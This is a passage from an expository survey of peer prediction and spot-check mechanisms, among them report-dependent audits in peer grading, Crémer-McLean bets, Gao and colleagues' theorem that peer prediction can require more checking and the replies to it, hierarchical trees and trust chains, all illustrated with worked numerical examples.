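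When a university investigates candidates before filling a post, losing the post can be the only penalty for lying. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) considers checks made after the prize is awarded, when the winner can lose only part of its value. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks a winner at random from the shortlist. It includes some weaker candidates because people with no chance of winning honestly would have nothing to lose by lying.

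### Checking some grades more often than others

Zarkoob and colleagues apply report-dependent checks to peer grading, where the reporter must also make an effort to learn the truth. In their model, several students grade an essay as good or bad, and the teaching assistant is exactly as accurate as they are. Reading costs a student c, and a student earns R, the bonus described earlier, only by matching the assistant on a checked essay. Everyone knows how common good essays are and how often readers make mistakes.

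Let P_aa be the probability that two careful readers both judge an essay good, and P_bb the probability that both judge it bad. Let P_ab be the probability that the first judges it good and the second judges it bad. A careful student matches the assistant with probability P_aa + P_bb, and one who writes "good" on everything with probability P_aa + P_ab. If "good" is the more common verdict, reading therefore raises the chance of a match by P_bb − P_ab, and the minimum rate for uniform checking is

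x* = (c/R) / (P_bb − P_ab)

Suppose 70% of essays are good, students and the assistant are each right 80% of the time, and reading an essay takes effort worth 0.06 of the reward. Then P_aa is 0.46, P_bb is 0.22 and P_ab is 0.16. The gain from reading is also only 0.06, so x* is 1 and the assistant has to grade every essay.

Zarkoob and colleagues show that the assistant can do less if the probability of a check depends on the student's own report. Let P_a and P_b be the overall probabilities that a careful reader judges an essay good or bad, which are 0.62 and 0.38 here. The best rates are:

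- for a "good" report, (c/R) × P_b / (P_aa × P_bb − P_ab²), or 30%
- for a "bad" report, (c/R) × P_a / (P_aa × P_bb − P_ab²), or 49%

If one student grades each essay, the assistant checks about 37% of essays overall. With a reward of 1, the student's expected pay, net of effort, is:

| | Assistant checks everything | Assistant checks 30% of "good" and 49% of "bad" reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 0.62 | 0.187 |
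| Always writes "good" | 0.62 | 0.187 |
| Always writes "bad" | 0.38 | 0.187 |

Under uniform checking, a student who writes "bad" on everything does far worse than one who reads. This extra deterrence is wasted, because a student who doesn't want to read will write "good" instead. The report-dependent rates make both ways of avoiding work just unattractive enough to deter students. The scheme checks the less popular answer, "bad", more often because each check is a chance to win the reward, and a student who reports "bad" is less likely to match the assistant and so needs more chances.

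The rule also works in some cases where uniform checking fails. If reading cost 0.10 of the reward, checking half of the "good" reports and 82% of the "bad" ones would get students to read, while even checking every essay would not. The advantage disappears when the two verdicts are equally common, because the two rates are then the same.

### Why a trusted grade can go unused

When several students grade the same essay, the instructor sometimes has the assistant's grade but doesn't use it to check every student. Suppose Ada calls an essay good and Max calls it bad. The instructor can draw a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is below 30, the assistant grades the essay and the instructor compares both students' reports with that grade. If it is between 30 and 49, the assistant still grades the essay, but the instructor compares only Max's report with the assistant's grade, and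 Ada earns nothing even if the assistant agrees with her.

Comparing her report too would take no more of the assistant's time, but she could then earn more by not reading. Suppose Max calls every essay bad, and the instructor uses every grade the assistant produces. Ada's "good" reports then have a 49% chance of a check instead of 30%. She would earn 0.305 per essay by writing "good" on everything, compared with 0.275 for reading carefully. To restore her incentive to read, the instructor would have to check "bad" reports more often, which would give the assistant more work. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that when one verdict is more common than the other, any rule that always uses the available grade requires more checking than theirs.

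Adding graders also increases the assistant's workload, because a single "bad" report is enough to raise the probability of a check to 49%. In the example, the assistant grades 37% of essays with one grader and 42% with three. In a case Zarkoob and colleagues work out, 80% of essays are good, readers are right 90% of the time and the reward is 25 times the cost of reading. Uniform checking then requires the assistant to grade 50% of essays, while the report-dependent rule requires 18% with three students per essay and 23% with ten.

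Much of this depends on assuming the same reward for both verdicts. A student cares about the probability of a check multiplied by the reward. If the instructor could give a reward of 1 for matching on "good" and 1.63 for matching on "bad", checking each report with 30% probability would give the same incentives. The assistant would then have less to do, and no grade would go unused. The rule is most useful to an instructor who can't adjust rewards like this. It requires the instructor to know how common good essays are, and the proof covers only two grades.

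In their proof, Zarkoob and colleagues also allow the probability of checking Ada to depend on everyone's grades, so the instructor could, for example, check her more often when she disagrees with Max. They find that the best rule ignores the other students' grades. For careful work to be a dominant strategy, Ada must want to read the essay even when nobody else does, and the grades of students who haven't read it contain no information about it. Peer reports could still be useful to an instructor who requires only that careful work be an equilibrium.

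### Using correlated reports instead of audits

Townsend also considers an economy with many people, but assumes that their returns are independent, so one person's return gives no information about another's. In two papers from 1985 and 1988, the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean studied a seller who wants to charge each buyer the full amount that an item is worth to them. They showed that if the buyers' private valuations are correlated in the right way, the seller can do this without verifying anything, as though the valuations were public.

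Their method works for loans too. Suppose a lender finances two farms in the same valley. Each farm is equally likely to have a good or a poor harvest, and there is an 80% chance that the two harvests match. A farmer repays 56 after a good harvest and 20 after a poor one, so falsely claiming a poor harvest saves 36. The lender requires any farmer who reports a poor harvest to accept a bet on the other farmer's report. The farmer wins 12 if the other also reports a poor harvest and loses 48 if the other reports a good one.

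If the other farmer is honest, the bet is fair for a farmer who really had a poor harvest, because a 0.8 chance of winning 12 offsets a 0.2 chance of losing 48. A farmer who had a good harvest expects the other farm to have done well too, so the bet loses 36 on average, which cancels the gain from lying. A slightly larger bet makes honesty strictly better, and the lender never has to visit a farm.

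With more than two possible facts, the method requires that a reporter's beliefs about the other reporters are never a weighted average of the beliefs they would have held if they had observed different facts. Otherwise, the lender can't design a bet that is fair to a reporter who honestly reports a fact and loses money for anyone who might falsely report it.

Crémer and McLean's mechanism is the economists' counterpart of peer prediction. In both, what a reporter knows affects what they expect others to report, and the payment rule relies on this. But Crémer and McLean's reporters already have their information, while payments in peer prediction must also compensate people for the effort of acquiring it.

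The method also works only if there is no limit on payments. A farmer who has earned 20 and repaid 20 can't pay another 48. The weaker the correlation, the larger the bets have to be. If the two harvests were the same only 55% of the time, the farmer would need a bet with a possible gain of 162 and a possible loss of 198. Farmers who dislike risk would refuse such bets unless the lender compensated them.

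The lender also has to know the correlation accurately. If it believes the harvests match 80% of the time but the true figure is 70%, an honest farmer with a poor harvest loses 6 on average. The bets in this example have the same weakness as output agreement. If both farmers report a poor harvest every year, each repays 20, wins 12 and keeps the rest. Without an inspection, the lender cannot tell whether the valley has had a bad year.

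## The proof that peer prediction can require more checking, and its assumptions

An instructor can combine the two methods by having the assistant check some essays and rewarding students for agreeing with each other on the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that for a large group of peer prediction rules, adding peer comparison doesn't reduce the number of checks. They subtitled the 2016 version of their paper "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". The result is surprising because peer comparison takes none of the assistant's time and uses information that a flat reward ignores.

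### A costly signal and a free one

In the model, each essay has a hidden quality. Reading an essay carefully takes a fixed amount of effort and gives the student a *high-quality signal*, an informative but imperfect impression of how good the essay is. Glancing at it takes no effort and gives the student a *low-quality signal*, such as the essay's length. In the simplest version, the low-quality signal is unrelated to quality, and every student perceives it identically. Students choose whether to read carefully and what to report, and they may misreport what they find.

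The instructor wants students to read the essays and report honestly, and wants to check as few of them as possible. The size of the rewards doesn't matter to the instructor, which makes sense for course marks or points on a website but not for wages.

The second signal matters because students can coordinate on it more easily than on quality. Two students who look at an essay's length will agree about it, even when careful readers disagree about the essay's merits.

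Gao and colleagues limit their results to *universal* rules, which an instructor can use with any group of three or more students without knowing the distribution of careful grades in advance. This excludes Miller and colleagues' original rule, which requires knowledge that few instructors would have, such as how often two careful readers of next week's essays will agree.

### Why reports don't reveal which signal students used

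Suppose half the essays are neatly formatted, and a student who glances at one judges its formatting correctly 80% of the time, with mistakes that are independent of other students' mistakes. Grades based on formatting have the same statistics as grades based on careful reading. In both cases, half the grades are "good" and two students agree on 68% of essays. An instructor who has only the grades can't distinguish the two cases, so any payment rule based on the grades pays the same in both. Under the chance-corrected rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, each student earns 0.18 per essay. Students who read keep 0.12 of this after the cost of effort, and students who glance keep all of it.

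The general proof works the same way. Suppose that under a universal rule, students honestly report a signal that takes effort to observe in equilibrium, and that another signal has the same statistics but takes no effort. Reporting the effortless signal is also an equilibrium and earns the same reward for less work, so every student prefers it. Gao and colleagues conclude that for every universal rule, there is some situation in which all students would prefer an equilibrium where nobody reads.

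Even when students can observe both signals without effort, no universal rule can guarantee that they prefer the careful equilibrium. If one signal earns a higher reward than the other, it may be the one the instructor doesn't want.

The proof shows only that a troublesome signal is possible for every rule. A particular class may not have one, or its students may not settle on it. Careful grading remains an equilibrium too, even if it isn't the one students prefer. The argument also applies beyond universal rules. Even an instructor who knew the statistics of careful grading couldn't use them to reject the formatting grades, because those grades fit the statistics perfectly.

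### Spot-checks with flat pay or with peer pay

A trusted report lets the instructor tell the signals apart. Gao and colleagues compare two schemes in which the assistant checks each essay with the same probability and the student's reward on a checked essay depends on the assistant's grade. The schemes differ only in the reward for unchecked essays, which is a flat amount in one and set by a peer prediction rule in the other.

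Suppose Ada and her classmates can all see how long an essay is, half the essays are long, and length is unrelated to quality. With flat pay and a stake of 1, the assistant has to check 25% of essays, as before.

Now suppose the instructor pays 1 for matching another student on each unchecked essay. Ada's expected pay per essay depends on what everyone does:

| | Checked essay | Unchecked essay | Cost of effort |
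|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads carefully | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Everyone grades by length | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ada reads, the others grade by length | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

At a 25% checking rate, each student nets about 0.64 per essay if they all read and 0.88 if they all grade by length. If only Ada reads, she nets 0.50, so the length equilibrium survives, and students prefer it. Students net more in the careful equilibrium only when the assistant checks at least about 68% of essays, and the length equilibrium disappears only at about 76%. With 300 students grading five essays each, the instructor needs about 1,020 checks to make students prefer the careful equilibrium, compared with 375 under flat pay.

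Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help here. Careful readers call half the essays good, and so do students who grade by length, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts 0.50 from the pay for an unchecked essay in every row of the table. This doesn't change the differences between the rows or the thresholds of 68% and 76%.

### How the proof works

An instructor who wants students to prefer careful grading to the length equilibrium can either remove that equilibrium or make it pay less. Gao and colleagues show that either approach requires at least as many checks as flat pay.

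To remove it, the instructor has to make Ada want to read when everyone else grades by length. Let p be the probability of a check. Reading raises her expected pay on checked essays by 0.24 × p and costs her 0.06. Under flat pay, that is all she has to consider. Under peer pay, she also loses 0.50 on each unchecked essay, because she stops matching her classmates. She reads only if

0.24 × p − 0.06 ≥ 0.50 × (1 − p)

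At a checking rate of 25%, the left side is zero and the right side is 0.375. These numbers depend on the rule, but the right side can't be negative if grading by length is an equilibrium when the assistant checks nothing and reading is free. In an equilibrium, nobody can raise their pay by being the only one to change strategy.

Making the length equilibrium pay less than the careful one leads to a similar condition. When everyone grades by length, each student earns 1 per unchecked essay, compared with 0.68 when everyone reads. The checks have to make up for this difference as well as for the effort:

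0.24 × p − 0.06 ≥ 0.32 × (1 − p)

Again, the left side reaches zero at 25%, the rate required under flat pay. The right side can't be negative if, before counting effort, students earn at least as much by coordinating on length as by reading.

Combining the two conditions gives Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper. Suppose that with no checks and no cost of effort, coordinating on the low-quality signal is an equilibrium that every student likes at least as well as the careful one. Then, for any cost of effort, a scheme that adds peer prediction to spot-checks needs at least as high a checking rate as one that adds flat pay. Flat pay also gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes careful work a dominant strategy rather than only the equilibrium that students like best.

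A smaller peer payment requires less extra checking but never becomes useful. If matching a classmate paid 0.1 instead of 1, the careful equilibrium would pay better once the checking rate reached about 34%. That threshold falls toward 25% as the peer payment approaches zero.

### Which payment rules the result covers

Gao and colleagues then verify that each published universal rule they know of meets the theorem's condition. For this step, they assume that every student perceives the low-quality signal identically and that the signal is equally likely to indicate each possible grade. They also assume that the instructor subtracts chance agreement when scoring checked essays.

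The assumption about equally likely grades is less restrictive than it seems, because students can turn almost any visible feature into a grade. For example, they could write "good" if an essay's title has an even number of letters, and the instructor would see a plausible mixture of grades.

The result covers rules that pay for agreement on a single item, including output agreement and the *peer truth serum* that Boi Faltings and colleagues proposed in 2012, which pays more for agreeing on an uncommon answer. It also covers rules that compare reports across several items, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh, those of Shnayder and colleagues, and two from 2015, one by Vijay Kamble and colleagues and one by Goran Radanovic and Faltings. Five papers from 2012 to 2014 present rules that ask people to predict what others will report, and the result covers these too, provided that the formula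 for scoring predictions treats all answers alike.

Students who all use a perfectly shared signal score well under all of these rules for much the same reason. With four equally likely grades, they always agree on the same essay and agree by chance on a quarter of unrelated ones. The chance-corrected rule then gives them 0.75 per essay, which is more than careful readers can earn, because careful readers sometimes disagree. If the rule also rewards predictions, students who all grade by length can predict each other's grades with certainty and earn the highest possible score.

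Gao and colleagues calculate that, under the peer truth serum, agents receive the same payment in both equilibria before accounting for effort. The theorem therefore shows only that adding this rule can't reduce the required checking rate, so "peer prediction can require more checking" is a better summary than "peer prediction makes things worse".

The result doesn't cover some designs, such as a hierarchy that Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed in 2015, in which the instructor checks a few students and uses the grades they give to judge the others. Gao and colleagues also assume that the probability of a check doesn't depend on the grades that students report. They suggest that relaxing this assumption could make checks more efficient, which Zarkoob and colleagues later confirmed for a flat reward with two possible grades.

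### The reply

Xu and colleagues write that their results "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They compare Gao and colleagues' model with the one in Zhang and Schoenebeck's *High-Effort Crowds* (2023), in which peer prediction performs well, and find three differences that could explain the disagreement. Grant Schoenebeck co-wrote both *High-Effort Crowds* and the paper by Xu and colleagues.

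#### Adding up payments across tasks

In Gao and colleagues' model, a student's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each essay. Zhang and Schoenebeck show that such schemes can be very expensive when nobody's pay may fall below zero. Suppose full effort costs a worker $10 and scores 10 points on average, while 90% effort costs $9 and scores 9.9. To make up for the extra $1 of effort, the extra tenth of a point must be worth $1. Each point must then be worth $10, so a diligent worker earns $100 on average for $10 worth of effort. The buyer could deduct $90 from everyone, but workers with unlucky scores would then owe money.

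Zhang and Schoenebeck instead propose a tournament, in which the buyer ranks workers by score and pays fixed prizes by rank. Points that everyone earns no longer cost the buyer anything, since they don't affect the ranking. A tournament can tempt workers to take risks with their reports to win a top prize. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that adding random noise to the scores can remove this temptation in a winner-take-all tournament, but noise also weakens the incentive to work.

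Tournaments reduce the cost of motivating careful work, but they don't stop students from coordinating on length. If the prizes are fixed and all students behave alike, the average student earns the same amount whether everyone reads or nobody does. Not reading saves effort, so students prefer any equilibrium in which nobody reads. The instructor can't make the careful equilibrium more attractive, so they have to check often enough to remove every equilibrium in which nobody reads.

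This problem doesn't arise in Zhang and Schoenebeck's model because they assume that a worker who makes no effort gets a random signal, independent of everyone else's. Lazy workers therefore have nothing to coordinate on. Xu and colleagues make the same assumption in their simulations.

#### Fixing the size of the payments

Xu and colleagues also object to Gao and colleagues' assumption that the payment function is fixed, calling it "extremely restrictive". The required checking rate depends on the stake, so it can be almost anything.

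They are right that a figure like 25% means little unless the stake is also given. But changing the stake doesn't reverse the comparison, because the theorem holds for any size of payment. If every match paid 25, whether with the assistant or with a classmate, flat pay would require checks on 1% of essays. With peer pay, the careful equilibrium would pay more than the alternative only if at least about 58% were checked. If only the reward for matching the assistant rose to 25, the figures would be 1% for flat pay and 6% for peer pay.

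The objection is stronger for a buyer who pays in cash, because the checking rate is then only part of the cost. Suppose the stake can't exceed 1 and students get nothing for unchecked essays. A careful student then earns 0.185 per essay under spot-checking, and the instructor must also pay for checks on a quarter of the essays. Under output agreement without checks, a reward of one third for each match is just enough to keep Ada reading when Max reads, and it costs the instructor about 0.23 per student per essay. Output agreement is cheaper if a check costs more than about 0.17, as long as the students do read.

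Xu and colleagues measure the total a buyer must pay to sustain a given level of effort in an equilibrium where everyone works equally hard, assuming that people honestly report what they find. Gao and colleagues ask how many checks it takes to make students prefer careful work to the alternatives. A rule that does well on the first measure can do badly on the second.

#### Perfect agreement on the free signal

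The most important objection is to the assumption that students who don't read the essays all see exactly the same thing. Real students might disagree about whether an essay counts as long, or some might judge by length and others by grammar.

Gao and colleagues had already relaxed this assumption. They dropped "makes things worse" from the title of the journal version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2019). In an extended abstract of that article (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), they assume only that students' superficial impressions are more correlated with each other than their careful judgments are, and they allow those impressions to be somewhat informative about quality. They acknowledge that a large class might not agree on which feature to use, but suggest that students who each combine several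 features, such as length, spelling and vocabulary, could still give similar grades.

The example shows how much agreement is necessary. Suppose students judge length imperfectly, so that two who grade by length agree on fewer than 100% of essays, and the instructor uses the chance-corrected rule for unchecked essays. The careful equilibrium then pays more than the length equilibrium from the following checking rates, compared with 25% under flat pay:

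| Agreement between students who grade by length | Checking rate with peer pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 31% |
| 68% | 25% |
| 65% | 14% |
| 62% or less | 0% |

Two careful readers agree about quality 68% of the time. Peer pay makes the instructor check more if students agree about length more often than that, and lets the instructor check less if they agree less often. The theorem therefore doesn't require students to agree perfectly about length, but they must agree about it more often than about quality.

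If length is also somewhat informative about quality, both schemes need more checks. If everyone perceives length identically and grading by it matches the assistant's grade 60% of the time, the required checking rate rises to 43% under flat pay and about 83% under peer pay.

### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

Xu and colleagues also argue that the theorem is close to circular. If reading took no effort, any amount of spot-checking would get students to read, since reading raises their chance of matching the assistant. But the theorem applies only to peer prediction rules under which students would prefer not to base their grades on quality even if reading took no effort. Xu and colleagues conclude that such a rule is, by assumption, equivalent to zero spot-checks, or has a Spot Check Equivalence of zero in their terminology. They therefore find it unsurprising that adding the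 rule doesn't help.

This objection is partly fair, since most of the result follows from the condition, with only a few lines of algebra. But the condition describes a peer prediction rule used alone, while the conclusion is about combining the rule with checks. It wasn't obvious that a rule that fails alone would also be useless as a supplement. Gao and colleagues also derive the condition for each published rule, rather than assuming it, from the existence of a signal that students can get without effort and on which they agree perfectly. The assumption open to dispute is that such a signal exists, which depends on the task and the people doing it.

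The charge also uses a different standard of success from that of Xu and colleagues, who compute Spot Check Equivalence at an equilibrium in which everyone is already making an effort. By their standard, output agreement isn't worthless in the running example, since careful grading is an equilibrium even with no checks. It fails only if the instructor also requires that students prefer this equilibrium to the one based on length.

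In their introduction, Xu and colleagues describe the goal of Gao and colleagues as making high effort an equilibrium. If that had been the goal, the comparison in this example would have been reversed, with peer pay needing no checks and flat pay needing 25%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a buyer should worry about which equilibrium people will reach.

Xu and colleagues concede that the theorem could still support "a very strong critique" of peer prediction, because many real tasks have signals that take little effort to observe, such as the authoritative tone of a language model's answer.

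Six years earlier, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) had made the point more forcefully in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*. They called the effect of cheap signals on previous peer prediction rules "devastating" and designed a new rule to counter it. In their example, which uses invented but plausible numbers, evaluators judge an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time and its writing style correctly 90% of the time. Two evaluators then agree on 58% of essays if they judge quality and on 82% if they judge style. The style signal is imperfect, but agreement on it is still higher, as the theorem requires.

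Kong and Schoenebeck also consider a more sophisticated rule, which pays evaluators for *mutual information*, a measure of how much one person's reports reveal about another's. In the example, an evaluator who notes only an essay's length and style earns about 98% as much as one who also judges its quality, even if the other evaluators assess all three. The remaining 2% is unlikely to make a careful reading worthwhile.

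### How far reporters have to trust each other

The two standards of success are extremes. One asks only that Ada read if all her classmates do, and the other that students prefer the careful equilibrium to the alternative. In practice, Ada is likely to be unsure what her classmates will do. The example can be used to work out how many of them she must expect to read before she reads too, if the rest grade by length and everyone perceives length identically:

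| Essays checked | Flat pay for unchecked essays | Peer pay for unchecked essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Ada doesn't read | She reads if at least 82% of the others do |
| 10% | Ada doesn't read | She reads if at least 79% of the others do |
| 25% | Ada reads whatever the others do | She reads if at least 74% of the others do |
| 50% | Ada reads whatever the others do | She reads if at least 56% of the others do |
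| 76% | Ada reads whatever the others do | She reads whatever the others do |

An instructor who can check a quarter of the essays should therefore use flat pay. Adding peer pay would give Ada a reason to grade by length whenever she suspects that more than about a quarter of her classmates are doing so.

With a 10% checking rate and a stake of 1, flat pay fails because the checks don't make reading worth the effort. Peer pay might work, but only if students are confident that most of their classmates are reading. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares only the checking rates at which each scheme meets its guarantee, not which scheme is better for an instructor who can't reach either rate. But if the instructor can raise the stake to 2.5, flat pay works at a 10% checking rate, and Ada no longer has to guess what her classmates will do.

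## Mechanisms that stretch a few checks through comparison between reporters

In the combined schemes that Gao and colleagues studied, a check on an essay affects only the students who graded it. A check can affect more students if the instructor also uses it to learn whose grades to trust, and then compares other students' grades with theirs. Some designs built on this idea need only a handful of checks, however large the crowd. They all rest on assumptions about why two reporters agree, and a shared signal that takes little effort to observe damages some of them far more than others.

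### Mixing trusted reports in with the rest

The simplest approach keeps an existing peer prediction rule but sometimes replaces the peer. *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2005) starts from the scheme of Miller and colleagues, which pays customers according to how well their rating predicts another customer's. With some probability, it replaces the other customer's rating with one from an independent authority, which makes always claiming a good experience riskier.

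Jurca and Faltings calculate how likely a check against a trusted rating must be before honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. With two kinds of product and customers who get the wrong impression 10% of the time, the required probability is mostly between 60% and 80%. This is probably more checking than the buyer needs, because these customers already have their opinions and the buyer doesn't have to pay for effort. If the buyer paid a flat fee whenever there was no trusted rating, any chance of a check would make honesty the best choice for a customer with no outside reason to lie.

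One proposal is to save money by reusing trusted ratings. A single trusted rating of a product can score everyone who rated it, so if the threshold is to check 70% of ratings and each product has 100, the buyer needs seven trusted ratings per thousand. But customers must then wait for their money until all the ratings are in, and the trusted rating goes out of date if the product changes. Reuse works just as well with flat pay, and it saves little in peer grading, where perhaps three students read each essay. An easily observed signal such as the brand name does little extra harm, because the threshold must already be high enough to deter customers from agreeing perfectly by always saying "good".

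Dasgupta and Ghosh need far fewer trusted reports because their rule pays nothing for blind agreement. Suppose 5% of a class would grade carefully without any reward, but the instructor doesn't know who they are. If everyone else writes "good" on every essay, Ada earns zero on average by doing the same. If she reads the essays, she earns 0.18 whenever the instructor compares her with one of the conscientious students, or 0.009 per essay overall. Once payments are large enough that this gain covers her effort, idleness is no longer an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that any positive share of trustworthy reporters is enough, with no extra payment for agreeing with them.

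The payments have to be large. To raise 0.009 to 0.06, the instructor has to multiply every payment by about 7. Once the whole class is reading, each student earns 1.20 per essay for effort worth 0.06. If only 1% of the class were conscientious, each student would earn 6.00 per essay. Careful, honest work also isn't the only equilibrium left, because everyone except the conscientious students could still read the essays and report the opposite of what they found, though in the example this pays 1.08 instead of 1.20.

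Grading by length defeats this design. If the students who aren't conscientious grade this way, Ada has a reason to read only when at least about 74% of her comparisons are with conscientious students, however large the payments. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't cover this case because, in their model, anyone who makes no effort guesses at random.

### A tree with the checker at the top

An instructor can prevent students from coordinating with each other by deciding who judges whom. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2016) proposes arranging reporters in a tree. Suppose each student grades five essays. The assistant, at the top, regrades one essay from each of five students. Each of those students shares one essay with each of five students below them, and so on down. The instructor penalizes students who disagree with the person directly above them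 on the essay they share, and doesn't reveal which essay that is.

Four layers hold 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 students, and the assistant still grades only five essays. Regrading one essay from every student would take 780 checks.

When students in one layer read the essays honestly, those in the layer below have a reason to do the same. Students in the first layer face an ordinary spot-check on one essay in five, so they read if the penalty is at least 1.25. Students in the second layer can work this out, so they expect to be compared with someone who has read the essay. That person is right 80% of the time rather than 90%, which lowers the gain from reading from 0.24 to 0.18 and raises the necessary penalty to 1.67. Students in every lower layer are also compared with someone who is right 80% of the time, so a penalty of 1.67 is enough for them too.

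Nobody's penalty depends on the people beneath them, so no other equilibrium can take hold. In the general proof, workers choose how much effort to put into avoiding mistakes. Every worker in every equilibrium keeps their error rate below a target ε if the penalty is at least

k × m / (1 − 2ε)

where k is the number of tasks per worker and m is the marginal cost of accuracy on one task when the error rate is ε. With a smaller penalty, errors can creep up from layer to layer until they pass the target. An earlier version for classrooms, *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016), reaches the same conclusion for numerical grades when the penalty grows with the square of the discrepancy.

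The students need to know which layer they are in but not who is above them, and hiding the names makes it harder to collude. If they don't know their layer, each of the 780 students has only a 0.6% chance of facing the assistant, and de Alfaro and colleagues show that giving the same answer to everything then becomes an equilibrium again.

Students in this tree have no incentive to grade by length as long as they believe that the people above them have read the essays, because length matches a careful superior's grade only half the time. In theory, this makes the tree the most robust of the designs that rely on peers, but it depends heavily on that belief. A student who thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that their superior graded by length does better to grade by length too, however large the penalty. One lazy student near the top could therefore make a whole branch unreliable.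 The proof also assumes that students' mistakes are independent. If confident prose misleads most people who read an essay, students lower down gain by repeating the mistake, and the assistant never sees their work.

### Measuring workers through shared tasks

Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, object that the tree is unfair because workers near the top get more accurate judges. In the example, a careful student fails 26% of comparisons in the first layer and 32% further down. Goel and Faltings use gold questions to measure the accuracy of a few workers, then measure everyone else through tasks they share with someone already measured, correcting for that person's mistakes.

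Suppose gold questions show that Ada is right 80% of the time, for good and bad essays alike. Another student, Bea, grades some of the same essays and agrees with Ada on 74% of them. Let b be the probability that Bea is right. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.8 × b + 0.2 × (1 − b) = 0.74

which gives b = 0.9. The instructor now knows that Bea is more accurate than Ada, without having checked any of Bea's work.

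Bea might be better at recognizing good essays than bad ones. The full method therefore looks separately at the essays that Ada called good and those she called bad, which gives two equations for Bea's two accuracy rates. It also requires the overall share of good essays, which the buyer can estimate from the gold questions. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The buyer gives a first group of workers batches that mix gold questions with new tasks, and measures their accuracy on the gold questions.
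2. The buyer pays each worker in proportion to their accuracy on good items plus their accuracy on bad items, minus 1.
3. If a worker's answers are related to the truth at all, the buyer puts some of that worker's new tasks into batches for the next group.
4. The buyer measures and pays the next group through these shared tasks, and repeats the process until every task has enough answers.

Bea's score is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and Ada's is 0.6. Someone who marks every essay "good" scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does someone who tosses a coin. Paying 0.10 per essay for each point of score just covers Ada's effort, and this rate doesn't have to rise when gold questions become rarer, because every worker gets a score.

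Bea's expected score doesn't depend on Ada's honesty either. If Ada reported the opposite of what she found, she would get only 20% of the gold questions right. Bea would then agree with her on 26% of essays, and the same calculation would still give 0.9. Goel and Faltings prove that careful, honest work is the best strategy whatever the others do, provided that workers treat all the tasks in a batch alike (a *uniform strategy*). A worker who could recognize the shared tasks would take care only with those. If every worker answered blindly, the buyer could never extend the chain and would have to give everyone gold questions.

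The proof also assumes that workers share a very large number of tasks. With fewer, the scores are noisy. In the equation above, an error of 0.06 in the agreement rate shifts b by 0.10, so each step multiplies the sampling error in that rate by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If Ada were right only 60% of the time, the multiplier would be 5. Each step also inherits the error in the previous worker's score. If everyone is right 80% of the time and each comparison uses 100 tasks, the typical error in a worker's measured accuracy is roughly:

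| How the buyer measures the worker | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Directly, on gold questions | 4 percentage points |
| One step away from the gold questions | 9 |
| Two steps away | 12 |
| Three steps away | 14 |

Goel and Faltings simulated four rounds of hiring, with 5, 25, 125 and 625 workers. Some workers answered honestly, some answered blindly, and some reported the opposite of what they found. Thirty gold questions, given only to the first five workers, were enough to separate the average pay of the three groups. Individual pay would be much less reliable. With 30 shared tasks and workers who are right 80% of the time, the typical error three steps from the gold questions is about 26 percentage points, so some careful workers would earn less than careless ones.

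Goel and Faltings ran a small trial with 129 workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers averaged 79% accuracy when this payment rule was explained to them and 71% when they were promised performance bonuses without details. The trial didn't test the method the chain is meant to replace, which is giving everyone ordinary gold questions, so it can't show whether the chain works as well.

A signal that takes little effort to observe but is unrelated to quality can't enter the chain. For example, a student who grades by length is right half the time on gold questions, so the buyer pays the student nothing on average and doesn't use those answers to measure anyone else.

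A slightly informative signal is much more dangerous. Suppose grading by length is right 62.5% of the time. A student who does this can still serve as a yardstick for others, because the buyer requires only that the yardstick's answers be related to the truth. If Bea also grades by length, she agrees with that student on every essay, and the equation gives her an accuracy of 250%. Ignoring effort, she earns almost seven times what she would by reading as accurately as Ada. Even if the buyer caps her measured accuracy at 100%, she does better than a reader who is right 80% of the time. Without a cap, grading by length becomes the better choice if as few as one in ten of the yardsticks do it.

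The equation fails because it assumes that two workers' mistakes are independent given the truth. Workers who consult the same language model violate this assumption because they share all its mistakes, and the model is still right more often than chance.

### Correcting for a noisy stand-in

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) applies a similar correction to probability forecasts, such as the chance that a scientific finding will replicate. A proper scoring rule normally requires the outcome, but this method uses a noisy stand-in, such as another person's answer, and adjusts the score for the stand-in's errors.

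Suppose the stand-in is wrong with probability e, whatever the truth is. Let S(good) and S(bad) be the scores that Ada's forecast would earn if the essay were known to be good or bad. When the stand-in is "good", the buyer pays

[ (1 − e) × S(good) − e × S(bad) ] / (1 − 2e)

and when it is "bad", the two scores trade places. If Ada gives an essay an 80% chance of being good, a common scoring rule (1 minus the squared error) would pay her 0.96 if it is good and 0.36 if it is bad. With a stand-in that is wrong 20% of the time, she gets 1.16 or 0.16 instead. If the essay is good, she expects 0.8 × 1.16 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.96, and if it is bad, she expects 0.36. On average, her pay is the same as if the buyer knew the truth. But the gap between the two payments grows from 0.60 to 1.00, which is the factor of 1/0.6 again.

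The buyer can measure the stand-in's error rates with gold questions, but Liu and colleagues also show how to estimate them from reports alone. Suppose 70% of essays are good and students are right 80% of the time. Any one student then says "good" on 62% of essays, any two both say it on 46%, and any three all say it on 36%. These figures give three equations, which the buyer can solve for the share of good essays and the two error rates.

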